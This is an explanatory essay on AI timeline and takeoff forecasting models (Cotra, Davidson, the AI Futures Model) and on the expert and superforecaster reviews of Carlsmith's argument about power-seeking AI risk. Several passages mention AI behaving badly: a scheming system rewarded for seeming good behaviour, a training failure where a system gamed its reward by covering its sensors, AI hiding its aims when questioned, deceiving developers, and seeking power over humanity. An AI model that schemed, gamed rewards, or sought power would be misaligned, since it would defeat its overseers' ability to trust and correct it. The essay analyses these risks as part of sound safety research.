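The second and third steps can be combined into one quantity, effective compute, which is computation multiplied by the efficiency gained through algorithmic progress. Halving the computation required brings a developer as close to the goal as doubling the budget.

Suppose that training a transformative system requires a trillion times more effective compute than anyone can afford today. That is a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains about 0.56 orders of magnitude annually, and the gap closes in about 22 years. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it gains about 1.03 orders of magnitude annually, and the gap closes in about 12 years.

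A model with such uncertain inputs can still produce a fairly definite date because even large errors in the estimated requirement move the date by only a few years. At the slower rate, an estimate that is ten times too high delays the date by less than two years, and one that is a thousand times too high delays it by about five and a half years.

Cotra's own assumptions about prices, spending and algorithms differ from both of those growth rates and, for the medium-horizon anchor, multiply to about 2.6-fold growth a year after 2025. The gap between a budget of 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and a requirement of 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> is about 7.9 orders of magnitude. At that rate it closes in about 19 years, so the curves meet around 2044. They meet around 2037 for the short-horizon anchor and around 2029 for the lifetime anchor. These simplified figures use only the medians and ignore the ceilings.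 The ceilings matter most for the long-horizon and evolution anchors, where developers would reach the spending cap long before they could afford the training run.

### From six anchors to a probability for each year

Cotra treated each anchor as a probability distribution over possible requirements rather than averaging these dates. Most of the distributions are very wide. The short-horizon anchor, for example, allows for a larger or smaller model than she expected, horizons from one second to 17 minutes, and different relationships between network size and data. Together, the six distributions span more than 20 orders of magnitude.

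For any given year, the model calculates what share of each anchor's distribution lies below the affordable amount of computation, multiplies that share by the anchor's weight, and adds the results. Suppose, with invented shares, that this amount covers 90 percent of the distribution for the lifetime anchor, 60 percent for the short horizon, 30 percent for the genome anchor, 25 percent for the medium horizon, 5 percent for the long horizon and none for evolution. With Cotra's weights, these shares contribute 4.5, 12, 3, 7.5, 0.75 and 0 percentage points respectively, which gives a probability of about 28 percent that a transformative training run is affordable by that year.

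Repeating this calculation for every year produces a rising probability curve. The anchors that require less compute account for most of the probability in the early years, and those that require more add to it later. A reader who thinks short horizons will be enough can give the short-horizon anchor more weight and get earlier dates without changing anything else. Cotra published conservative and aggressive versions of her inputs alongside her best guess.

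With Cotra's best guesses, the chance that the computation would be affordable was about 8 percent by 2030, a little under 50 percent by 2050 and about 78 percent by 2100. It reached 10 percent in 2031 and 50 percent in 2052. According to Epoch AI, Cotra rounded 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She gave that median alongside her 15 percent chance by 2036. Forecasters now widely consider the median too late, partly because algorithms improved faster than she assumed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

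### What the date refers to

Cotra's model estimates when a developer could obtain enough computation to train a "transformative model", a single system that would have transformative effects if people ran many copies of it. Transformative AI could arrive later than that because of a shortage of data, or sooner through specialised systems. The estimate also leaves out whether anyone would choose to do the training run.

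Cotra thought the model gave too high a probability of transformative AI in the near term, because it leaves out regulation and other obstacles that could hold up a project with enough computation. She thought the probability was too low for later decades, because researchers would by then probably have found methods that don't depend on scaling up those of 2020. Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, and Epoch AI suggests treating the date when it becomes affordable as a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI arrives by any route.

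Cotra nevertheless used nearly the same numbers for both questions. She later said that the model's results were close to her overall view in 2020, because her other ways of thinking about timelines gave her little reason to move away from them. Her probabilities still "bounced around quite a lot". When she released the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described the estimates as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the key graphics on social media.

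## How does a takeoff simulation estimate the speed of change?

Cotra projected prices, budgets and algorithms along trends she chose in advance. These trends stay the same however much chip design work AI can do by 2035. But AI that can help improve chips and algorithms speeds up the growth of the inputs to the next AI. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) adds this feedback to Cotra's approach and simulates the result in what Davidson calls the Full Takeoff Model.

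### From 20 percent to 100 percent

Davidson measures takeoff as the number of years between when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. It includes a plumber's decision about how to fix a leak, but not the physical work of fixing it. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI could "readily" automate a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year by making this a priority, and if there were enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace the people doing the task.

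World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour, so automating 20 percent of tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson calls 20 percent a fairly arbitrary starting point. He thought AI might reach 5 percent through a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, while at 50 percent it might already be transforming the economy. The end point concerns what AI could do, so regulation or caution might still keep most people in their jobs when AI reaches it.

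### Round the loop

Davidson tracks the effective compute in the largest training run:

Effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software efficiency is how much more a FLOP achieves than it did with 2020 algorithms. The simulation recalculates all three quantities at each short time step.

Davidson expects spending to rise sharply once companies and governments "wake up" to AI's economic potential, which he assumes will happen when AI can automate 6 percent of tasks. From then on, the world's spending on AI computation doubles about every three years in his model, and the share of that computation used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. He lets spending on one run pass Cotra's cap of about $200 billion and keep doubling about every three years until it reaches about 1 percent of world output.

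For hardware, Davidson fitted past improvements in chips to past spending on research. He found that each doubling of cumulative research had produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. He did the same for software, where the data were much weaker, and got about 1.25 doublings. The two relationships are:

FLOP per dollar ∝ *R*<sub>h</sub><sup>5</sup>

Software efficiency ∝ *R*<sub>s</sub><sup>1.25</sup>

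*R*<sub>h</sub> and *R*<sub>s</sub> are the total research so far on hardware and on software, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Because the totals include past research, each doubling takes more work than the one before. Davidson expects human researchers alone to double software efficiency about every 2.2 years after the wake-up. FLOP per dollar doubles about every three years at first and then more quickly.

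The simulation next converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can perform. In Davidson's central case, a training run of 10<sup>32</sup> effective FLOP produces AI that can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and a run of 10<sup>36</sup> produces AI that can perform all of them. He assumes that hardware and software research tasks are somewhat easier to automate than other tasks, so by the time AI can do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive work, it might already do 40 percent of the research.

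Automation then increases the amount of research done in a year, so chips and algorithms improve faster and the next training run is larger. Automation also helps fund that run by speeding up economic growth. If growth rises from 3 to 7 percent a year, spending on training grows 4 percentage points faster.

### How the remaining tasks limit research

AI that writes code instantly may still have to wait for people to decide which experiments to run. To represent this, Davidson used a standard equation from the economics of automation. Leaving out physical equipment, it is roughly:

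*Y* = [(1 − *x*) × *h*<sup>ρ</sup> + *x* × *a*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

*Y* is the research done in a year, compared with what people would do alone. The variable *x* is the share of tasks that AI has automated, *h* is the amount of human work on each remaining task, and *a* is the amount of AI work on each automated task. The parameter ρ determines how well extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which means that extra work doesn't make up for a shortage elsewhere very well.

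Suppose AI automates half the tasks. Human researchers can then move to the other half and put twice as much work into each task, so *h* is 2. If AI only matches that effort, *a* is also 2 and research doubles. If the number of AIs is unlimited, *a*<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks to zero, but research rises only eightfold because people still do half the tasks. In general, the boost lies between 1/(1 − *x*) and the cube of that number. That is about 1.25 to 2 at 20 percent automation and 4 to 64 at 75 percent. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late, when few tasks are left for people.

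Some work requires machines and can't be done by people or AI, so the full simulation assigns a fixed share of tasks to physical equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no extra equipment would raise economic output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the computation available for experiments takes the place of equipment. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a separate equation of this type for hardware research, software research, and the production of goods and services.

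### One pass with round numbers

Suppose the largest training run uses 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> effective FLOP and AI has automated half of all research tasks. Suppose people alone would add 5 percent to cumulative hardware research this year and 25 percent to cumulative software research, rates close to Davidson's. AI doubles both additions, the smallest boost possible under the equation at 50 percent automation.

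| Change over one year | People alone | With half of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent on the largest run | × 1.25 | × 1.25 |
| Cumulative hardware research | × 1.05 | × 1.10 |
| FLOP per dollar | × 1.28 | × 1.61 |
| Cumulative software research | × 1.25 | × 1.50 |
| Software efficiency | × 1.32 | × 1.66 |
| Effective compute | × 2.1 | × 3.3 |

By the end of the year, the largest run uses about 10<sup>34</sup> effective FLOP. If each factor of ten automates another 20 percent of tasks, AI can now do 60 percent of them, which boosts research in the next pass by a factor of at least 2.5 instead of 2.

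The full simulation includes some factors that slow the takeoff, which this example leaves out. New chip designs take time to reach factories, and doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their progress because some of them duplicate each other's work.

### The training requirement and the gap

When Davidson varied his inputs one at a time, two affected takeoff speed the most. One is the training requirement, which is the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks. The other is the effective FLOP gap, which is the training requirement divided by the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform only 20 percent of those tasks.

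Davidson derived his central value for the training requirement, 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms, from Cotra's median for transformative AI, which was about 10<sup>35</sup>. He multiplied her figure by ten because performing every cognitive task is more demanding. Most of the uncertainty in her biological anchors therefore carries over to his simulation.

Davidson had less evidence for the size of the gap. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2. After trying both, he guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20 percent of tasks to all of them, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and IQ among people suggest only one or two. The gap could also be small if companies find it hard to automate part of a job, because AI would then have to do nearly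 the whole job before it was much use. It could exceed five orders of magnitude if the first 20 percent of tasks need only short-horizon training and the rest need long horizons. Davidson settled on four orders of magnitude and considered anything from one to eight plausible.

A reviewer who answered *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objected to how Davidson combined this evidence. AI may find some jobs much harder than others even when people find them about equally hard, so the human comparisons give only a minimum for the gap. If one line of evidence implies a gap of at least two orders of magnitude and another implies at least four, the gap is at least four, rather than the average of three. This objection seems right, and it suggests that Davidson's estimate of the gap is too small and his takeoff too fast, if the rest of his framework holds.

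If the training requirement stays at 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, shrinking the gap from four orders of magnitude to two shortens takeoff but delays full automation. AI can now perform 20 percent of tasks only after a run of 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP instead of 10<sup>32</sup>. Takeoff is shorter because training runs need to grow less between that point and full automation. Full automation arrives later because researchers spend more years without much help from AI.

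A lower training requirement usually makes takeoff faster as well as earlier. It leaves less room for a wide gap, and developers would reach the gap while still using a small share of the world's chips, so they could cross much of it by using more chips.

Davidson also considered letting trained models think for longer, which can substitute for a larger training run. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson estimated that by the time a developer could use 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP for training, there would be enough computation to run about 10 trillion copies of the AI. Using some of that computation to let the AI think for longer could make the training run needed for full automation 10 to 1,000 times smaller. In his central case, this brings full automation forward by about five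 years.

### Three years, with a wide spread

*Takeoff speeds report*, the full text of Davidson's study, starts with a hand calculation that divides the gap by the speed at which effective compute grows. Human investment alone would add about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take about eight years. The simulation includes more obstacles, which lengthen the crossing time to about 12 years if AI does none of the work. Automation shortens it to about five years.

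These figures use one best guess for each input. To allow for uncertainty, Davidson and Epoch AI ran the simulation 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. They redrew any combination that implied AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of AI research. This ruled out many of the wider gaps and lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The median takeoff time was 2.9 years. The simulation results in the table assume that full automation arrives by 2100.

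| Probability that takeoff is shorter | Simulation | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

Davidson adjusted the simulation's results using his own judgment. He raised the probability of a takeoff in under a year because AI might improve in a sudden jump. Otherwise, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff because of delays that the simulation leaves out.

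The median date for full automation was 2043, about ten years earlier than in Cotra's model, although Davidson used her estimates of the training requirement. Most of the difference comes from AI's contribution to research and economic growth. When he lowered the median requirement to about 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, the date moved to 2033 and the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years.

Davidson expected the next step, from AI that matches professionals at every cognitive task to AI that greatly surpasses them, to take less than a year. He thought there would be enough AI workers to increase the labour going into software research more than tenfold. He and a co-author, Houlden, later examined this stage more closely in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

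Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a public website where a reader who agrees with the reviewer about the gap can widen it and see the effect on every later year.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, applies a similar feedback loop to a single leading AI company in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model simulates how AI automates the company's software research, and takes the growth of the company's computing power and human workforce as inputs. The group says that computation and algorithms have advanced faster than Davidson expected, and that updating his simulation gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

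The new simulation has two main milestones before AI research becomes fully automatic. One is the Automated Coder. If this AI appeared today, the company could remove all its human coders and work as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, while using no more than 5 percent of its computation on the AI.

A Superhuman AI Researcher must also match the company's best human researcher in "research taste", the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. It can use another 1 percent of the computation for this. An AI at this level makes all the human researchers obsolete. The final milestone is superintelligence. At virtually every cognitive task, a superintelligent AI would be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional.

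Davidson had used the brain to estimate how much computation these abilities might require. The AI Futures Project thought that by 2025 the performance of real systems was better evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of the coding tasks it can complete, based on how long they take people. The project extended the trend in time horizons, chose the horizon it thought an Automated Coder would need, and worked out the effective compute required to reach it.

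That time horizon was hard to estimate. Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, asked whether a month would be enough or 100 years might be needed. An AI that outperformed people at coding tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. The modellers therefore expected the doublings to come faster and faster. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, steady doubling would delay the Automated Coder by five years.

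In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that the method had "huge weaknesses" and added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how much faster software engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled engineers' speed and that the gain over working without AI was doubling every five months. He thought an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. A 20-fold speed-up is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but the current uplift is uncertain, partly because it relies on engineers' own estimates.

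### How the model represents research skill

Faster coding lets a company run more experiments, up to the limit of its computing power. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each one. The model multiplies the two:

Research effort = research taste × experiments completed

The simulation bases its scale for taste on differences between people. A median researcher scores 1, and someone at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations higher, scores 3.7. AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time its effective compute doubles. AI replaces the researchers it surpasses, and the company's overall taste is the average across the remaining researchers and the AI. This average rises only slightly while AI replaces the weakest researchers, but rises more once AI outperforms the best.

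The modellers estimated how fast AI climbs this scale from how quickly it passed through the human range on other measures. They had nothing to calibrate the scale against beyond the best humans. Nine standard deviations above the median would mean finding experiments about 50 times as valuable, before the model's upper limits on taste take effect, and no human researcher has been that good.

Whether progress keeps accelerating after full automation depends largely on two numbers. The first, *m*, is how many times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. The second, β, is how many times research effort must double to keep software improving at the same rate after its efficiency doubles. If *m* is larger than β, better taste more than makes up for harder problems, and AI research could accelerate without more computation or coding. With the central inputs, *m* is about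 0.25 and β is about 0.32, so each doubling of research speed from taste alone takes 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of the model's simulations, each doubling is faster than the last. Takeoff can still be quick in the rest because the company also acquires more computing power.

In the same August update, Lifland and colleagues accounted for the time it takes to train a new model before a software improvement can have its full effect, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely. A simpler version of the approach, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), had reached its median date by extending early-2026 rates of progress.

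### What the simulations leave out

Neither simulation treats training data as a separate input. Davidson leaves it out, and the AI Futures Model implicitly assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. A data shortage could therefore make their predicted dates too early, as in Cotra's model.

The AI Futures Model also leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which Davidson includes in some form. Largely because of these omissions, Lifland's own estimate of the probability of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years is 60 percent, compared with the model's 43 percent.

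Both simulations use smooth curves, so a sudden invention doesn't fit easily into either. Davidson's reviewer thought that a new way of prompting or designing language models could "rapidly" complete the path to full automation within a few years. An example was chain of thought, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. The reviewer doubted that a steady rise in software efficiency could represent such an advance. The reviewer also noted that progress can't become arbitrarily fast if each improvement takes a minimum time to put to use, but Davidson's simulation has no delay between developing AI and deploying it.

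Davidson's spending assumptions are also much cruder than his treatment of research. He set investment to rise when AI can do 6 percent of tasks, rather than modeling how investors compare costs with expected profits. *GATE* (2025), a later model from Epoch AI, makes investment respond to what AI can do and includes the cost of expanding computing capacity quickly.

Neither Davidson nor Lifland and colleagues tried to predict whether people would deliberately slow AI down. Lifland and colleagues forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and Davidson allows for ordinary testing but not for an unusual effort to delay. Davidson's simulation can estimate when AI could add $10 trillion a year to the world economy, but not when AI will be able to deceive its developers or whether AI will seek power over them.

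## Does splitting an argument into premises show where readers disagree?

A reader who rejects Carlsmith's 5 percent can assign different probabilities to his six premises and calculate a new total. Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to do this, and *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2021) collects their answers. Twelve reviewers, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, agreed to have their comments published. An academic economist also wrote a review but kept it private. The published totals range from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent, a factor of nearly four million. Seven are below Carlsmith's 5 percent and five are above it.

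### The invited reviewers

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the highest total, and David Thorstad, a philosopher, gave the lowest. Ben Garfinkel and Leopold Aschenbrenner both reached totals near half a percent, but they assigned different probabilities to the premises. Soares's 77 percent comes from the three-premise version of the argument, while the table shows the rougher numbers he gave for all six premises.

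| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Aschenbrenner | Garfinkel | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 25% | 30% | 75% |
| Incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 90% | 40% | 15% | 0.1% |
| High-impact failures: over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 65% | 50% | 30% |
| Disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 95% | 20% | 30% | 0.5% |
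| Disempowerment is a catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 98% |
| Product | 5.1% | 69% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.00002% |

Dividing one person's probability for each premise by another's shows where they disagree. The six ratios multiply to the ratio of their totals. Carlsmith's total is about 13 times Garfinkel's, and the largest ratios are 2.7 for alignment difficulty and 2.2 for timelines. Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would be feasible, but his total is much lower, mainly because his probabilities were 400 times lower for alignment difficulty and 80 times lower for disempowerment.

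In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel explained his 15 percent by comparing aeroplanes with trousers. Planes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it. Anyone can make trousers explode by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers produces an exploding pair by accident. He thought it an open question whether a murderous AI system is more like a crashing plane or an exploding pair of trousers. He also doubted that training on human feedback could produce a world-conquering system, because the system would presumably make clumsy attempts at violence or manipulation first, and people would have to keep rewarding them. Carlsmith replied that he worried more about people rewarding the good behaviour of a scheming system.

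In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help an agent achieve many goals, but objects that agents have several goals at once. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Carlsmith's conclusion requires AI systems to want power so much that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. In one known failure of training, a system rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head. Thorstad thinks this and the other known failures are far too small to support the claim that AI systems would want power that much.

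He also asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cancer cure faster, and it refused on moral grounds. This seems like weak evidence, because a system hiding its aims would give the same answer.

Garfinkel and Thorstad both doubt whether capable planners seek power by default. This doubt seems to appear mainly in the low probabilities they give for alignment difficulty, though Garfinkel's is 150 times higher than Thorstad's. The table shows where they both disagree with Carlsmith, but not why much the same doubt led them to such different numbers.

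The disempowerment row raises a more tractable dispute about how people would react to a trillion-dollar AI disaster. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Aschenbrenner expected people to contain it, because other AI systems and rival armies would stand in the way and governments could bomb the data centres. He thought society was, if anything, too cautious about new technology, and cited the decision to suspend a Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects.

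In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) drew the opposite lesson from the same pandemic. Although it had cost about ten trillion dollars, he bet that governments wouldn't stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. He also expected that few AI systems would be able to cause a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith found the virus example fairly compelling, though he pointed to the strong reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island. People can at least study how governments responded to earlier disasters.

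Carlsmith's way of dividing the argument didn't suit every reader. Garfinkel had trouble judging the trillion dollars of damage separately from disempowerment, since the damage could mean anything from a financial crash to a pandemic, and he would rather have skipped that step. Aschenbrenner counted mostly catastrophic forms of disempowerment in his 20 percent. If he had included milder ones, he would have lowered his 50 percent for catastrophe. Soares replaced APS systems with his own idea of AI worth worrying about. Some of the differences between their estimates therefore come from interpreting the premises differently.

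### Twenty-one superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with a strong measured record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term questions. Good Judgment, which organises them, had 21 review Carlsmith's report under a $231,000 contract with Open Philanthropy, and labelled ten of the 21 AI experts. In September 2022, each answered alone nearly the same questions as the invited reviewers. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and other superforecasters could join in. It reopened the questions for final updates in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares the final medians with Carlsmith's own numbers.

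| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the column | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Total stated | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

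By May 2023, the superforecasters' median probabilities for the premises on timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty were all higher than Carlsmith's. Multiplied together, they come to 42 percent, compared with 21 percent for Carlsmith. So the superforecasters were roughly twice as confident that people will be able to build APS systems, will have strong incentives to do so and will find safe ones much harder to build.

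The disagreement is all in the other three premises, whose probabilities multiply to 0.5 percent for the superforecasters and 25 percent for Carlsmith. The biggest difference is over disempowerment, which the superforecasters put at 5 percent and Carlsmith at 40 percent. The superforecasters mostly expected people to avoid a trillion-dollar disaster, and to contain one if it happened.

Someone who saw only the totals of 1 and 5 percent could easily have wrongly assumed that the gap arose because the superforecasters thought advanced AI was far off, and sent them Cotra's work on computing trends. Even complete certainty about timelines would have raised the product of the superforecasters' medians by only a quarter, from 0.21 to 0.26 percent.

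The catastrophe premise is a partial exception, because Carlsmith regards it as largely a question of ethics. A good record of predicting elections doesn't qualify anyone to judge how bad a future under AI control would be. But replacing the superforecasters' 40 percent for this premise with Carlsmith's 95 percent raises the product of their estimates to only 0.5 percent, so most of the gap remains.

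### One percent or a fifth of one percent

The May 2023 medians multiply to about 0.2 percent, a fifth of the total that the superforecasters gave. This looks like a contradiction, but medians don't multiply. Suppose three forecasters consider two premises:

| Forecaster | Premise A | Premise B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Second | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Third | 10% | 10% | 1% |
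| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

Each forecaster is consistent, and their median total is 9 percent, yet the two premise medians multiply to 1 percent. The product of the medians can also exceed the median total. In September 2022, the superforecasters' product was about three times their median total.

Some individuals contradicted themselves. One superforecaster's probabilities for the premises multiplied to 0.4 percent, but the same person put the whole argument at 15 percent. Another gave 7, 5 and 6 percent for the last three premises and 5 percent for the whole argument, although this person's probabilities for all the premises multiply to less than 0.01 percent. This forecaster seems to have estimated how likely each event was as of 2022, without assuming that the earlier ones had happened. If so, the contradiction comes from misunderstanding conditional probability and is weak evidence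 of the person's view of AI.

Wording also affected the forecasts, as with the superforecaster who gave separate answers for two definitions of "strategic awareness." The group also put only 40 percent on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, half its figure for APS systems. Carlsmith notes that the two terms are defined differently, so the answers are compatible, but he isn't sure the definitions justify such a large gap. If AGI arrived by 2070, the group saw a 6 percent chance that loss of control over it would lead to an existential catastrophe by 2200. That question covers an extra 130 years, so its answer isn't directly comparable with the 1 percent.

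### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares's more basic complaint was that Carlsmith had not done enough about the multiple-stage fallacy, the tendency of added premises to lower the final probability. If readers give each premise about 50 percent, six premises yield 1 in 64, or 1.6 percent, and three yield 12.5 percent. Soares pointed out that Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between the two, and he worried that it mostly reflected the format.

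Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, gave the fallacy its name. The usual example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and put his chances at about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. His win alone doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, but whatever got him through the early stages probably made him more likely to get through the later ones.

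A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the world will turn out to be either careless or careful about AI, with equal probability. In a careless world, each of three bad events has a 90 percent chance of happening, and in a careful world each has a 10 percent chance. Considered separately, each event has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying gives 12.5 percent. The correct probability that all three happen is much higher:

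½ × 0.9<sup>3</sup> + ½ × 0.1<sup>3</sup> = 36.5 percent

If one of the events happens, the world is probably careless, so the chance of another rises to 82 percent. If two happen, the chance of the third is 89 percent. Multiplying 50, 82 and 89 percent gives the right chance that all three happen. Using 50 percent for every event makes the result too low.

Carlsmith's premises are conditional, so a reader who follows the instructions should already be using the higher numbers, but people may not manage to do this. Soares's own total fell from 77 to 69 percent when he went from three premises to six. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, gave numbers that multiply to 44 percent but put the overall risk at 65 percent, partly because he was worried about the fallacy. In a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Garfinkel said he was surprised that his premises implied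 only 0.4 percent, because he would have predicted closer to 2 percent.

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some conclusions do depend on many things happening. For example, the chance that someone wins the lottery and is shortly afterwards eaten by a shark while being struck by lightning should be tiny. If one underlying cause would make several premises true together, such as a very fast takeoff or general incompetence in how civilisation responds, he would make that cause a premise. He saw no such link between how hard alignment is and when APS systems arrive. He also argued that almost any version of the argument needs three claims: advanced AI arrives, alignment is difficult, and people fail to solve the problem.

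This is a good answer to the charge that Carlsmith padded the argument with needless steps. But it doesn't show that readers raise their probabilities for the later premises far enough, and Carlsmith told Garfinkel he was sympathetic to the idea that the format had lowered the numbers.

Good Judgment tried to test for this effect by asking the superforecasters whether the product of their premise probabilities differed significantly from the total they would have estimated directly, and in which direction. The question is sensible, but the answers can't reveal much because someone who has just worked through six premises can no longer make a fresh estimate. In September 2022, about a dozen of the 21 gave totals that match the product of their premise probabilities, apart from rounding, so those totals provide no independent check. A better test would be to ask one group for the premise probabilities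 and another only for the total.

### Splitting up safety

A writer can also turn the argument around and list what humanity needs to survive. In Soares's example, people need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research community that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to be moderate might put 50, 75 and 60 percent on these, which leaves a 22.5 percent chance of survival. These weren't Soares's own numbers. His point was that moderate-looking probabilities can make either outcome seem unlikely, depending on which one the writer splits into steps.

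Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubted that survival requires all three. People might survive with less than 20 years' warning, for example. The 22.5 percent is therefore too low, as is his own product, because each leaves out other routes to the same result. Still, a reader could use each list to check the other. Someone who gets 5 percent for catastrophe from one and 22.5 percent for survival from the other has 72.5 percent unaccounted for and needs to re-examine both lists.

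Eli Lifland, who later worked on the AI Futures Model, made a related criticism in his review. He wanted to think about AI the way players of strategy board games often plan, around positions from which they would probably win. He thought Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to ask whether a particular AI system will take over, when safety requires that no developer deploy a system that does. Suppose ten developers could each build such a system, and each has a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If their chances are independent, the probability that all ten avoid it is 35 percent. A reader who pictures a single developer would put the danger at 10 percent instead of 65 percent.

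Carlsmith objected that a full account of success would also have to cover human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland agreed that those risks were outside the report's scope, but he still wanted to know which states of the world would be stable enough to avoid a catastrophe. His probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30 percent.

### What argument changed

The superforecasters had a detailed report, a platform for debating it and several months to change their minds. They became more worried about alignment difficulty but moved further from Carlsmith on the last three premises. Some of this change may be due to the people who joined after the first round.

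Carlsmith, who had by then raised his own overall estimate above 10 percent, moved only slightly towards the superforecasters' estimates. Few arguments in the reviews he had read persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about 2070, where they have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does. But he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view, because higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident in it.

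A later project brought together people who were concerned about AI and people who were sceptical to look for the sources of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that neither group moved substantially towards the other. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart, and the institute expected the answer to one of the best short-term questions identified in the project to narrow that gap by about one point. The groups were closer on whether AI would do severe harm of some kind over the next thousand years, with medians of 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned group.

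Carlsmith suspects that much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give considerations that everyone already knows. For example, Aschenbrenner and Soares both had the pandemic in mind when they gave estimates of 20 and 95 percent, respectively. Such weights are hard to argue about, but Carlsmith thinks successful forecasters may have their greatest advantage in choosing them. If so, the superforecasters' numbers could deserve more trust than their written reasons.

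## Does an explicit model show which of its assumptions matter?

Cotra gave numerical estimates of how fast algorithms, computing prices and budgets would change, so five years later anyone could compare them with what had happened. In 2025 John Crox used data from Epoch AI to make this comparison for Davidson's simulation, which shares many of Cotra's assumptions. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, then used Crox's results to explain why Cotra's median of about 2050 now looked too late.

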